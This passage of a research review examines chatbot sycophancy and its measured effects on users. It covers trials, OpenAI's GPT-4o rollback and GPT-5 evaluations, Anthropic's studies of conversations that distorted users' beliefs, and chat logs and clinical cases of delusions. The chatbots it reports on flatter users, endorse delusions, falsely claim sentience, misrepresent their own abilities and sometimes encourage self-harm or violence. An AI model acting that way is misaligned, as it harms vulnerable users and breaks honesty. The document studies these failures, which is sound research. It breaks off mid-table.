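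Naveed and Fain found a similar preference in ratings. On five-point scales, people given the objective version rated it 0.78 points lower for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust than people given the version with no added instructions rated theirs. The strongly sycophantic version did no better than the one without added instructions, so a company may gain little by making an already agreeable model more flattering. Because the instructions changed both disagreement and tone, the study can't show whether people disliked being contradicted or disliked being contradicted tactlessly. The difference matters for design because tactlessness would be much easier to fix.

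These results make it more plausible that some users would leave a chatbot that stopped flattering them, and that a competitor could attract them. But choosing between three unlabelled chatbots after a few minutes is much easier than giving up a familiar product, and almost half of the participants chose a version that didn't flatter them. A longer trial also suggests that people may miss the friendlier version less than their first impressions would imply.

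### Graded doses of friendliness

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied "relationship-seeking", a behaviour related to sycophancy. A relationship-seeking model jokes, claims to have feelings and experiences, tells the user about itself and shows interest in the user's life. The researchers controlled the strength of this behaviour with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the internal activations of Llama-3.1-70B. They multiplied the vector by different amounts to produce five versions, from cold and formal (−1) through the unaltered model (0) to extremely friendly (+1). On this scale, the median model released in 2025 scored about 0.28.

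Each of 2,028 UK adults talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed personal and emotional topics or British politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. On scales of 0 to 100, people with the friendlier versions reported 6.0 points more sadness when conversations ended and 5.8 points more interest in future AI companionship than people with the colder ones. They also reported feeling 10.3 points more understood by the chatbot.

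The friendlier versions were 11 points more engaging in the first session but only 4 points more by the twentieth. People tired of the friendly chatbots and slowly warmed to the formal ones. A company that compares two versions in a single session would overestimate how much users will prefer the friendly one a month later. But sadness at parting increased over the month, mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access.

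Attachment was highest at a moderate level of friendliness, around +0.5, and lower at +1, where people seem to have found the chatbot excessive. If that curve holds for other models, a company that toned down its chatbot from +1 to +0.5 would improve its score on a test of companionship behaviour but make its users more attached, while a reduction from +0.5 to 0 would make them less attached. The curve comes from one model and would need replication, but a company can't tell from a benchmark score which side of the peak its chatbot is on.

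Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, meaning that their sadness at parting rose over the month while their liking for the chatbot fell. They calculate that one additional person would show this pattern for every 23 people given a friendlier version instead of a colder one, or for every 11 if the conversations were also emotional. These figures are less clinical than they sound because the classification depends on the direction of the two trends, so even a slight increase in sadness could count. People also generally tired of the friendly versions, so more of those users would have met the criterion that liking fell, even if attachment had been the same.

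The month of friendlier conversation had no detectable effect on a combined measure of depression, anxiety and wellbeing (0.00 standard deviations, −0.05 to 0.05), or on a measure of loneliness and social connection (0.04, −0.02 to 0.10). These narrow intervals rule out all but very small average harms in this population over that period. Early signs of attachment therefore changed without a corresponding change in health, which is a reason to be cautious about using them as surrogates. Harm could still develop later, or occur in too few people to change the average.

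At the end of the month, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. That was about twice the rate among 1,506 other people who had talked to a version only once, but people were not randomly assigned to the two studies. On average, participants were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to the friendlier versions than to the colder ones.

### Using a chatbot more, or at all

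The topic and amount of conversation may affect people more than how flattering the chatbot is. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people assigned to emotional topics scored 8.6 points higher out of 100 on reliance on the chatbot than those assigned to politics. The effect of friendliness on reliance was 2.7 points. The group assigned to emotional topics also ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations).

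*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports another four-week trial, which researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran with 981 people. They assigned participants to text or voice versions of ChatGPT and to different kinds of conversation. The assigned conditions had no significant effect on outcomes such as loneliness and emotional dependence, but participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes.

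The researchers randomised the type of chatbot and conversation but let participants choose how much to use the chatbot, so heavy use may not have caused the harm. A lonely person may talk to a chatbot more because she is lonely. Adjusting for loneliness at the start would not fully solve this, because someone whose relationship ended in the second week might both use the chatbot more and be lonelier at the end. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, as De Freitas points out. It did not vary sycophancy either, so its null result provides little evidence about the effects of flattery.

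*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) reports a French trial that randomly assigned people to two groups. One was asked to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the control group carried on as usual. The trial had 12,365 participants, according to Osmonbekov's Fortune report, *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (2026). The AI group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood. They also ate more dinners alone and spent less time in person with friends and family.

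This trial is stronger evidence than a correlation between heavy use and loneliness, because the researchers created the difference in use. It is also the only trial here that found a change in time spent with other people. But the treatment included setting aside time every day to dwell on personal matters, which could lower people's mood without any AI, and the control group had no comparable task. Assigned daily conversations may also affect people differently from conversations they seek out. Fréget suggested to Fortune that AI conversations may sometimes reinforce grievances or prolong rumination. If so, sycophancy would play a part, but the trial did not compare the chatbot with a less sycophantic one.

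A smaller trial did give its control group a daily task. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), a summary from the University of British Columbia, describes how every day for two weeks, 296 first-semester students texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. De Freitas cautions that the students in the texting group had briefly met in person beforehand, which gave them an advantage over the chatbot group.

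Memory is another feature that might cause attachment without flattery, and two trials have tested it. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people saw a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations as slightly more of a friend, but memory did not affect how much they liked it or their psychological health. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. One chatbot remembered earlier sessions, another had information from a questionnaire, and a third had no information about the user. How close people felt to the chatbot, and how competent and useful they found it, changed mainly because of repeated use and not personalisation, though personalisation did affect how they shared information and sought advice. Five days is a short time for memory to have an effect, but the evidence so far gives little reason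 to treat it as a major cause of attachment.

To separate the effect of personal conversation from that of flattery, researchers would need to randomise both in the same trial.

### Small updates, vulnerable people and clinical harm

The table collects the main results on users themselves. "Not varied" means that the trial tested something other than sycophancy.

| Trial | Difference in sycophancy | Outcome | Effect | Duration | Population |
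|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own conflict, live chat | Affirming or disapproving | Belief in being right | +1.03 on a 7-point scale | One conversation | 800 US adults |
| Own conflict, live chat | Affirming or disapproving | Likelihood of returning | +0.61 on a 7-point scale | One conversation | 800 US adults |
| Personal advice | Affirming or neutral | Preference for close others over AI | 0.37 points weaker (*d* = 0.19) | Three weeks | 1,364 US adults in four groups |
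| Personal advice | Affirming or neutral | Satisfaction with social interactions | 0.19 points lower (*d* = 0.20) | Three weeks | 1,364 US adults in four groups |
| Personal advice | Affirming or neutral | Time spent with others | No clear change | Three weeks | 1,364 US adults in four groups |
| Policy discussions | User's framing accepted in 20 to 72% of test replies | Frequency of changed opinions | No clear change | Three discussions | 200 US adults |
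| Graded friendliness | Not varied | Sadness at parting | +6 on a 100-point scale | Four weeks | 2,028 UK adults |
| Graded friendliness | Not varied | Emotional and social health | No clear change | Four weeks | 2,028 UK adults |
| Text or voice, different topics | Not varied | Loneliness, emotional dependence | No clear change | Four weeks | 981 adults |
| Daily personal conversations | Not varied | Loneliness, depressed mood | Both increased | 28 days | 12,365 French adults |

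These trials are good evidence that sycophancy can cause proximal changes in ordinary users, at least when the change in the chatbot's behaviour is large. Sycophancy affected users' judgement in both imagined and real conflicts, and it shifted where they would seek advice even when the comparison was a neutral chatbot.

Updates to a real chatbot are usually much smaller than the difference between the sycophantic and neutral versions in the three-week trial. If an update were a sixth as large and its effect shrank in proportion, an effect of *d* = 0.2 would become about 0.03. A company would then need roughly 14,000 people on each version to have the usual 80% chance of detecting it. A company with hundreds of millions of users could run such a test, but few academic groups could. It is also doubtful that the effect would shrink in proportion, because attachment peaked at a moderate dose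 of friendliness and equal steps on a benchmark had unequal effects on people.

Researchers also cannot combine the trials to estimate trial-level surrogacy, because the trials used different models, comparisons and outcomes, and most did not report benchmark scores that could go on a common scale. Naveed and Fain report both scores and outcomes, but for only four versions of one model, all made by changing its instructions.

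The participants were mostly adults who had signed up for paid online studies. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the effects were not concentrated among people with weaker social ties or more trust in AI, and Cheng and colleagues found effects across a wide range of personal traits. These findings suggest that people don't have to be unusual to be influenced, but they provide little evidence about people with psychosis or mania, whom none of these trials set out to study. Ethical safeguards also make the chatbots in experiments milder than some that people use. When Akbulut and colleagues saw in a pilot that their model was escalating the emotional content of conversations, they changed its instructions before the main trial.

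Trials of this size could hardly detect rare harms even if they had not excluded them. If 50 in every 100,000 users newly developed dependence harm each year, as supposed earlier, we would expect about 0.04 cases among the 1,364 people in the three-week trial. We would expect about half a case in the French trial, which had nine times as many participants.

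## Measurements from deployed chatbots

AI companies hold the conversations of hundreds of millions of users, so they can check their sycophancy scores against far more people than an experiment can recruit. OpenAI has twice published results for a model change from both offline evaluations (tests on a fixed set of conversations) and production traffic. Bad replies became much rarer in both, although the offline evaluations sometimes exaggerated the improvement. None of this work, by OpenAI, Anthropic or outside researchers, measured whether fewer users became harmfully attached or deluded.

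### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see the problem. They changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about a day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks OpenAI ran before releasing the update. Offline evaluations, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good. So did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and OpenAI looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies and usage. Some of the expert testers who talk to each model before release thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI decided to release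 the update based on the test results, despite the testers' unease.

In this episode, users' approval failed as a surrogate for a good chatbot. OpenAI was relying on it although it tends to favour flattery. The episode doesn't show that a sycophancy score failed, because OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process at the time. The update had also added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so OpenAI was both training and testing the model on approval and had no independent check. OpenAI believes that this reward and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy.

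OpenAI has since added sycophancy evaluations to the process and said that it would block a release over behaviour problems even if the A/B results looked good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people soon tire of, but it would do less about attachment, since someone who has given up friends for a chatbot may be very satisfied with it.

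OpenAI's staff recognised the behaviour within about three days from early usage data and user feedback, and the company quickly reversed the update. Staff could not have detected harms such as lapsed friendships that quickly, and users who enjoy flattery have little reason to complain about it. OpenAI published no estimate of how many users the update had harmed, if any.

### GPT-5 compared with GPT-4o

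GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports sycophancy results from an offline evaluation and from production. The offline evaluation used a fixed set of messages that resembled production traffic and might draw out a bad reply. GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main version of GPT-5 scored 0.052, a 64% decrease. In early A/B tests, OpenAI randomly sampled replies to real users and found that sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

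This A/B test is the best published evidence that a lower sycophancy score means less sycophancy in use. It assigned users at random, so the improvement is unlikely to come from differences in what people talked about. The improvement was slightly larger in the A/B test than in the offline evaluation.

OpenAI calls the production result preliminary and gives no margin of error or underlying rates. A 75% fall could mean that sycophantic replies went from 20% of all replies to 5%, or from 2% to 0.5%. The close agreement between the offline and production figures may also be partly luck, because the first is a score for the level of sycophancy and the second is a change in how common it was. A single comparison between two very different models is also too little to predict what a small update would do.

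OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5. It does not identify the grader it used in the A/B tests, but if that grader was similar, any kind of flattery overlooked in training would also be missing from the production figures. Such omissions could help explain GPT-5's high scores on ELEPHANT, which OpenAI did not design.

The A/B test also randomly assigned real users to a more or a less sycophantic chatbot, as a study of harm would need to. OpenAI reported only on the replies, though it could have surveyed both groups some weeks later about their friendships, their sleep or their reliance on ChatGPT. The system card describes emotional dependency as hard to measure, partly because it appears to be uncommon.

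### The October 2025 update

On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5 again to improve its replies to users in distress. The published figures measure compliance with OpenAI's written guides to good replies. In offline evaluations of conversations about psychosis, mania and delusions, the compliance rate rose from 27% to 92%, so non-compliant replies fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%. The table gives this reduction for each area, beside the reduction OpenAI estimated in production traffic.

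| Area | Non-compliant offline, August version | Non-compliant offline, October version | Offline cut | Production cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 73% | 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 3% | 94% | About 80% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% | 9% | 61% | 65% |

Replies improved in all three areas, both offline and in production. For mental health and emotional reliance, though, the two sets of results differ by more than the percentage reductions suggest. For mental health, the offline reduction of 89% leaves 11% of the bad replies, while the production reduction of 65% leaves 35%. Applying the offline result to real conversations would therefore have predicted about a third as many remaining bad replies as OpenAI found. The ratio for emotional reliance is about the same (6% offline and 20% in production).

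Part of this gap probably arises because OpenAI chose test cases that its existing models had handled badly. Chance alone would make a later model look better on those cases, as in the DelusionEval reruns.

For suicide and self-harm, the production cut is slightly larger than the offline one, but OpenAI attributes it to additional safeguards as well as the improved model. OpenAI had also started sending sensitive conversations that began with other models to safer ones. The offline figure depends heavily on the choice of evaluation. The addendum to OpenAI's system card lists two other self-harm evaluations, on which compliance rose from 87% to 93% and from 81% to 89%. Those are cuts in noncompliance of 47% and 44%, compared with 61% in the table.

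The offline and production figures both measure compliance with the guides that OpenAI used in training, so they could agree even if the guides were wrong. OpenAI also has to find the relevant conversations before it can grade them, and it says they are hard to detect. The sample may miss users who hide a delusion behind an ordinary request, as in half of the psychosis-bench scripts.

Clinicians provide a more independent check. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 replies and judged that the October version gave 39% fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o for mental health, 42% fewer for emotional reliance and 52% fewer for self-harm. The table excludes these figures because their baseline was GPT-4o, not the August version of GPT-5. The older baseline probably does not explain why the clinicians' figures are smaller than the automated graders'. Wu (2026) notes in *The User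 Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that OpenAI had already described GPT-5 as an improvement on GPT-4o in emotional reliance, and a worse baseline should make the measured improvement larger. The clinicians may have been stricter than the automated graders or seen harder conversations.

The clinicians agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. If half of the replies were undesirable, agreement by chance would be 50%, so this is about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The clinicians were also not fully independent of OpenAI, since the network of clinicians who advised the company had helped write its ideal replies.

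OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed signs of heightened attachment. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users that month, so these rates correspond to roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The signs are not diagnoses. OpenAI published only one estimate of each rate, so the figures don't show whether the update helped users. That would require estimates from before and after the update, or for users of each version.

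### The app and the programming interface

Outside researchers have no access to production traffic, but they can test the same app that the public uses. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the ChatGPT app and through the API. A language model played a trusting user who was open to strange ideas. Its 14 opening messages included several conspiracy theories and a claim to have slept two hours and be receiving a "signal". In the app tests, research assistants copied each message into ChatGPT by hand for 20 turns. Two assistants then marked every instance of eight behaviours in the replies and rated its strength from 1 to 3.

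The table shows the average total strength per reply for four of the behaviours.

| Behaviour | Interface, GPT-4o | Interface, GPT-5 | Change | App, GPT-4o | App, GPT-5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.98 | 0.77 | −61% | 1.66 | 0.78 | −53% |
| Reinforcing delusions | 6.59 | 1.02 | −85% | 3.57 | 1.06 | −70% |
| Escalating the drama | 3.01 | 0.11 | −96% | 1.73 | 0.28 | −84% |
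| Referring the user to help | 0.02 | 1.50 | About 75-fold rise | 0.81 | 0.85 | +5% |

GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o in both the app and the programming interface, which supports OpenAI's claim that it had reduced sycophancy. But every improvement looked larger through the interface than in the app. The gap was greatest for referrals to help, where a researcher who used only the interface would have concluded that GPT-5 was much better, although the total in the app hardly changed. The timing of referrals in the app did improve. GPT-4o's peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's increased as the conversation went on and the user presumably needed them more.

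Changes in sycophancy, which the researchers defined as overt praise, also poorly predicted how much more dangerous behaviour would change. In the app, sycophancy fell by about half, while the reinforcement of delusions fell by 70%. A company that measured only praise would have underestimated its progress on delusions, and could easily overestimate it after another update.

One possible reason for the gap between the app and the programming interface is that app users don't always get the model they select. Wu reports that the head of ChatGPT confirmed in September 2025 that the system could switch models partway through a sensitive conversation. Some of the replies that Kirgis and colleagues recorded as GPT-4o's may therefore have come from a safer model. The programming interface isn't known to switch models this way, so a benchmark run through it would miss a safeguard that app users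 have.

GPT-4o behaved worse through the interface than in the app, while the overall difference for GPT-5 was small and could be due to chance. Klem and Peters later found ChatGPT-5.3 more sycophantic in the app than through the interface. The direction of the error seems to depend on the model and on what the company has added around it, so testers can't apply a standard correction.

Results from the interface also go out of date. A test of GPT-5 in August 2025, using the same opening messages, found about ten times as much bad behaviour as good. By early October the ratio had reversed. Kirgis and colleagues warn that a model can change without its name changing. The October update probably explains the reversal, since OpenAI says that this interface always provides the version of GPT-5 then in use in ChatGPT. If so, an independent test detected a real improvement in the same month that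 OpenAI announced it.

The evidence is limited because each setting had only 14 conversations, the user was simulated, and the app's memory was off. Sycophancy was also among the hardest behaviours to grade. The two research assistants' ratings of its strength in each reply had a correlation of only 0.21, compared with 0.37 for reinforcing delusions and 0.68 for referrals to help.

### Signs of harm in conversations with Claude

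Anthropic has searched users' conversations with Claude for signs that a conversation changed what the user believed or did. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) had Claude models classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. The models rated how far each conversation could distort the user's view of reality. In a severe case, Claude confirms a delusion or supplies invented information. The models rated 0.076% of conversations as severe, or about one in 1,300.

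They then searched the more serious conversations for evidence that the user had adopted a false belief or acted on it, and found it in 0.048% of all conversations, or about one in 2,100. These users had accepted conspiracy theories or other unfounded beliefs that Claude had endorsed. Some then ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or prepared public announcements. Most still held the belief when the conversation ended.

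This is the closest measurement from deployed chatbots to a count of delusions in real users, but it only counts signs of them in single conversations. Researchers can't tell from one transcript whether the user already held the belief, or still held it a week later. Sharma and colleagues think the true rate is probably higher, because people can act on a false belief without telling the chatbot. False alarms, however, would make the estimate too high. If the classifier wrongly flagged one conversation in 5,000, those errors would account for about two-fifths of the cases.

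The researchers compared Claude's ratings with people's on a four-level scale and found that more than 95% were within one level. That is a loose standard for counting severe cases, because a conversation that a person rates moderate and Claude rates severe counts as a match.

Sycophantic validation was the most common way Claude distorted users' beliefs, and outright fabrication was rare. This finding supports the concern about sycophancy, but it is partly true by definition. The rating scale describes a conversation as mildly distorting if the AI "is sycophantic or fails to challenge minor factual errors", and as moderately distorting if it validates questionable beliefs. Any study using this scale would tend to find that sycophancy and distortion are correlated.

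Users who seemed more attached to Claude, more dependent on it or more vulnerable were also more likely to show signs of having been affected. The cause is unclear. Attachment might make people easier to mislead, or a person who is becoming unwell might both grow attached to a chatbot and adopt strange beliefs.

Sharma and colleagues also studied conversations that users had submitted with feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions appeared to rise, especially after May 2025, around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The mix of people who send feedback may have changed, so the rise doesn't show that the newer models were worse. Conversations with this potential also received more thumbs-up ratings than average, so user approval was a misleading sign of safety for Claude, as it had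 been for GPT-4o.

### Sycophancy in personal guidance

In *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic measured sycophancy in real use. It sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and identified about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. A classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when the user pushed back against Claude and 9% when the user did not.

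These differences between topics complicate comparisons over time. Relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations, and the average rate for all other topics works out at about 7%. If the proportion about relationships doubled to 24%, overall sycophancy would rise from 9% to about 11% even if Claude had not changed. An A/B test avoids this problem, but OpenAI does not say whether its production figures for October 2025 came from such a test or from comparing traffic before and after the update.

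Anthropic used what it had learned to write artificial conversations about relationships, then trained Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview on them. It tested the new models on real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. Each new model received the first part of a conversation as if it had written the replies, which makes changing course harder. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance.

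This stress test uses real conversations but is an offline evaluation. Anthropic reports the rate in live use before the change and the stress-test result after it, so it provides no before-and-after pair like OpenAI's. If some of the selected failures were Opus 4.6's own, chance would also make that model look worse than its successor. Running the original classifier on ordinary conversations with Opus 4.7 would show whether live use had improved as much.

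Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would have asked instead, and it suggests follow-up interviews. In 22% of the guidance conversations, users mentioned another source of support, such as family, friends, professionals or websites. That figure doesn't measure isolation, because many of the other users may have had people to talk to but not mentioned them.

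### The removal of GPT-4o

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5, users protested, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. Wu collected 61,846 posts on X from the "Keep4o" campaign between August 2025 and March 2026. Supporters were still campaigning in October 2026 and asking OpenAI to release the model for others to run, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位.

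*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the campaign as grief over a lost attachment rather than a considered judgement that the new model was less capable, but users' posts suggest more mixed motives. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. Many people also objected to losing the choice of model. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people writing for a public audience may exaggerate, so they can't be used to estimate how many users were attached to GPT-4o or how many were harmed by that attachment.

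The only measured effect on users comes from De Freitas's analysis of Reddit posts before and after updates to ChatGPT and Replika, reported in *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026). The share of negative posts in the ChatGPT forum rose from 20% in the 30 days before GPT-5's release to 33% in the 30 days after. About 15% of posts that expressed a loss of attachment also mentioned mental health, with terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope". De Freitas notes that these are markers in language and not clinical assessments.

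On this measure, users seemed to do worse after a change that had cut sycophancy by roughly 70%. This does not show that the reduction in flattery harmed them, because OpenAI had also removed a familiar model without giving users a choice, and upset people probably post more than contented ones. The reaction to Replika's update was stronger, with negative posts rising from 13% to 38%, even though that update removed erotic role play and was not aimed at flattery. This suggests that much of the distress came from losing a familiar companion.

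Distress after a chatbot changes can also come from ending a harmful attachment, much as a patient may feel worse for a while after stopping an addictive drug. To find out whether it did, researchers would have had to follow the same people for months and see whether they recovered, returned to their friends or moved to another chatbot. An analysis of forum posts over 30 days can't distinguish these outcomes.

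Newer models have also attracted loyal users. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that users again described the news as painful when OpenAI announced a retirement date for GPT-5.6 in November 2026. OpenAI had released the model after adding emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. If the complaints reflect attachment, the tests did not prevent it. But users also said that the replacement, GPT-6.2, was inferior, and people can be sorry to lose a good tool without depending on it.

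## Case reports, chat logs and clinical records

Some researchers collect the conversations of people who say a chatbot damaged their mental health. Others search psychiatric records for patients whose doctors mention chatbot use. The conversations are full of flattery, but the main study of them has no comparison group of similar users who stayed well. The studies of psychiatric records count patients but don't measure how sycophantic their chatbots were. So neither approach can show whether sycophancy was more common among people who were harmed than among those who weren't.

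### Chat logs from 19 people who reported harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The researchers recruited them through a survey, a support group and journalists. They excluded logs with no sign of delusions, so the sample can't show how common delusions are among people who report harm. Nine of the 19 had developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light, and nine logs involved the idea that the AI was sentient. One participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Of the messages where the model was known, 81% came from conversations with GPT-4o.

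The team read the logs and drew up 28 codes for what users and chatbots did. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then scored how well each code fitted each message, using the three previous messages as context. To check the results, the researchers labelled 560 messages without seeing Gemini's scores. The table gives the rate of six behaviours in the chatbots' messages, averaged across participants. The last column shows how many of Gemini's positive labels in this check matched the majority human label.

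| Chatbot behaviour | Share of messages | Labels that raters confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Affirming or encouraging the user | 65% | 15 of 18 |
| Giving the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Misrepresenting its own abilities | 37% | 5 of 14 |
| Summarising the user's messages back to them | 36% | 3 of 9 |
| Endorsing a delusion | 29% | 9 of 12 |
| Claiming or implying sentience | 21% | 13 of 14 |

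Some of these rates are probably much too high. In the half of the check that used randomly chosen messages, Gemini found the behaviour in question 49 times, but a majority of raters found it only 25 times. If the 4 in 13 ratio for grand significance held throughout the logs, the true rate would be about 12% instead of 37.5%, although 13 messages are too few for a reliable correction. There is stronger evidence for the high rate of affirmation and the frequent claims of sentience.

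The paper gives the overall share of sycophantic chatbot messages as more than 70% in one place and more than 80% in another. Users endorsed a delusion in 15.5% of their messages, about half the chatbots' rate.

Moore and colleagues also found that in the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations went on for more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side as after other messages at a similar point. Romantic replies may have kept people talking, but people who are absorbed in a conversation may also be more likely to turn it romantic, and a few long romantic role plays could produce much of the pattern.

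Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed users to help in 56% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in 10%. It did worse with the 82 messages about violence towards others, discouraging violence in only 17% of cases. The paper gives the rate of encouraging violence as 17% in one passage and a third in another. Even the lower figure may be too high, since raters agreed with Gemini on only 3 of the 10 messages it had labelled as facilitating violence.

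### Why these logs need a comparison group

A sycophancy rate of 70 or 80% doesn't show that sycophancy caused the delusions, because the same chatbots may have been as sycophantic with nearly everyone. For ordinary requests for advice, the figures range from 9% (Anthropic's classifier) to 72% (validation on ELEPHANT), depending on the definition, so a fair comparison would have to apply the same coding scheme to users with and without delusions.

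Suppose researchers found 100 people who had become deluded while using a chatbot and 100 similar users who had stayed well. If the chatbot had been highly sycophantic to 80 people in each group, sycophancy would not distinguish the groups. If it had been highly sycophantic to 80 of the deluded users but only 50 of the others, the odds of delusion would be four times as high with a highly sycophantic chatbot:

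(80/20) / (50/50) = 4

The two groups would need to have used the same model in the same months, for similar purposes, and to have had similar mental health beforehand. Raters should not know who became deluded, and they should grade only messages from before the first sign of a delusion. A deluded user gives a chatbot many more false statements to agree with, so if later messages were counted, the delusion could raise the sycophancy score even if sycophancy had not caused the delusion.

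Deciding whether to match people on hours of use is harder. Heavy users have more chances to receive a bad reply, which is a reason to match. But if flattery makes people talk longer, matching would hide part of the harm it does. Researchers could report the comparison with and without matching.

Recruitment can also bias the sample. Someone who became deluded while a chatbot politely disagreed with him would have little reason to join a support group for people harmed by chatbots. A sample from such a group would therefore contain a lot of flattery even if flattery had no effect on who became ill. Recruiting patients through clinics would avoid much of this problem.

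Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and Stanford plan to compare the chat logs of people with mental illness with their psychiatric histories and treatment records, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. This could show whether a delusion appeared before or after the chatbot began to endorse it. To find out whether sycophancy raises the risk, they would also need logs from people who used chatbots in the same way without getting worse.

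### Individual cases

Doctors who write up single patients can describe the order of events and rule out some other causes. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. He began using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis and gradually turned to it for advice about himself. Within eight weeks he had severe mania. He believed he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT consistently supported these beliefs, and he contacted several politicians about them.

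The patient's doctors found no drug use or physical illness. Seven months after leaving hospital, he had no symptoms and was working full time. Østergaard concludes that the case supports the idea that chatbots can lead to severe delusions.

It does make that idea more plausible, but mania often first appears in early adulthood, including in people without a family history. It also makes people sleep less, talk more and throw themselves into projects, so the heavy chatbot use may have been partly an early symptom. Recovery doesn't settle the question either, because manic episodes usually end.

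In other cases, the illness clearly came first or had another possible cause. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. Doctors had already diagnosed psychosis and prescribed medication when he started spending most evenings alone with an AI chatbot. The chatbot can't have caused the onset of his illness, but it may have hindered his recovery.

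*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents found thousands of messages between her and a chatbot, beginning three months before they took her to hospital. The chatbot had told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and had suggested that she had supernatural powers. By the time she reached hospital, she had delusions of grandeur and heard voices. But she also had a mild fever, fluctuating confusion and a week of total insomnia, which can be signs of physical illness, and her doctors investigated her extensively.

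*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes the chatbot as one of several interacting factors that affected the patient's behaviour, engagement with treatment and mental state, rather than the primary cause. This may describe many cases better than treating the chatbot as either the cause or irrelevant.

Lawsuits are another source of individual accounts. In November 2025, two legal organisations filed seven suits against OpenAI, alleging dependency, addiction, delusions and suicide. Such suits can reveal transcripts that researchers would otherwise never see. But these are allegations, and lawyers choose the passages that help their case, so the full logs would be much more useful than the excerpts.

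### Searches of patients' records

Two research groups have searched the records of large psychiatric services for mentions of chatbots. One used records from the Central Denmark Region, and Aarhus University's *New research* summarises its results. The other used records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee and published in *JAMA Psychiatry* in October 2026. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) gives the main figures, and Lee (2026), in *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가*, adds details of the method.

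| | Central Denmark Region | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| Period | September 2022 to June 2025 | December 2022 to April 2026 |
| Patients | 53,974 in psychiatric care | 215,712 who received mental health care |
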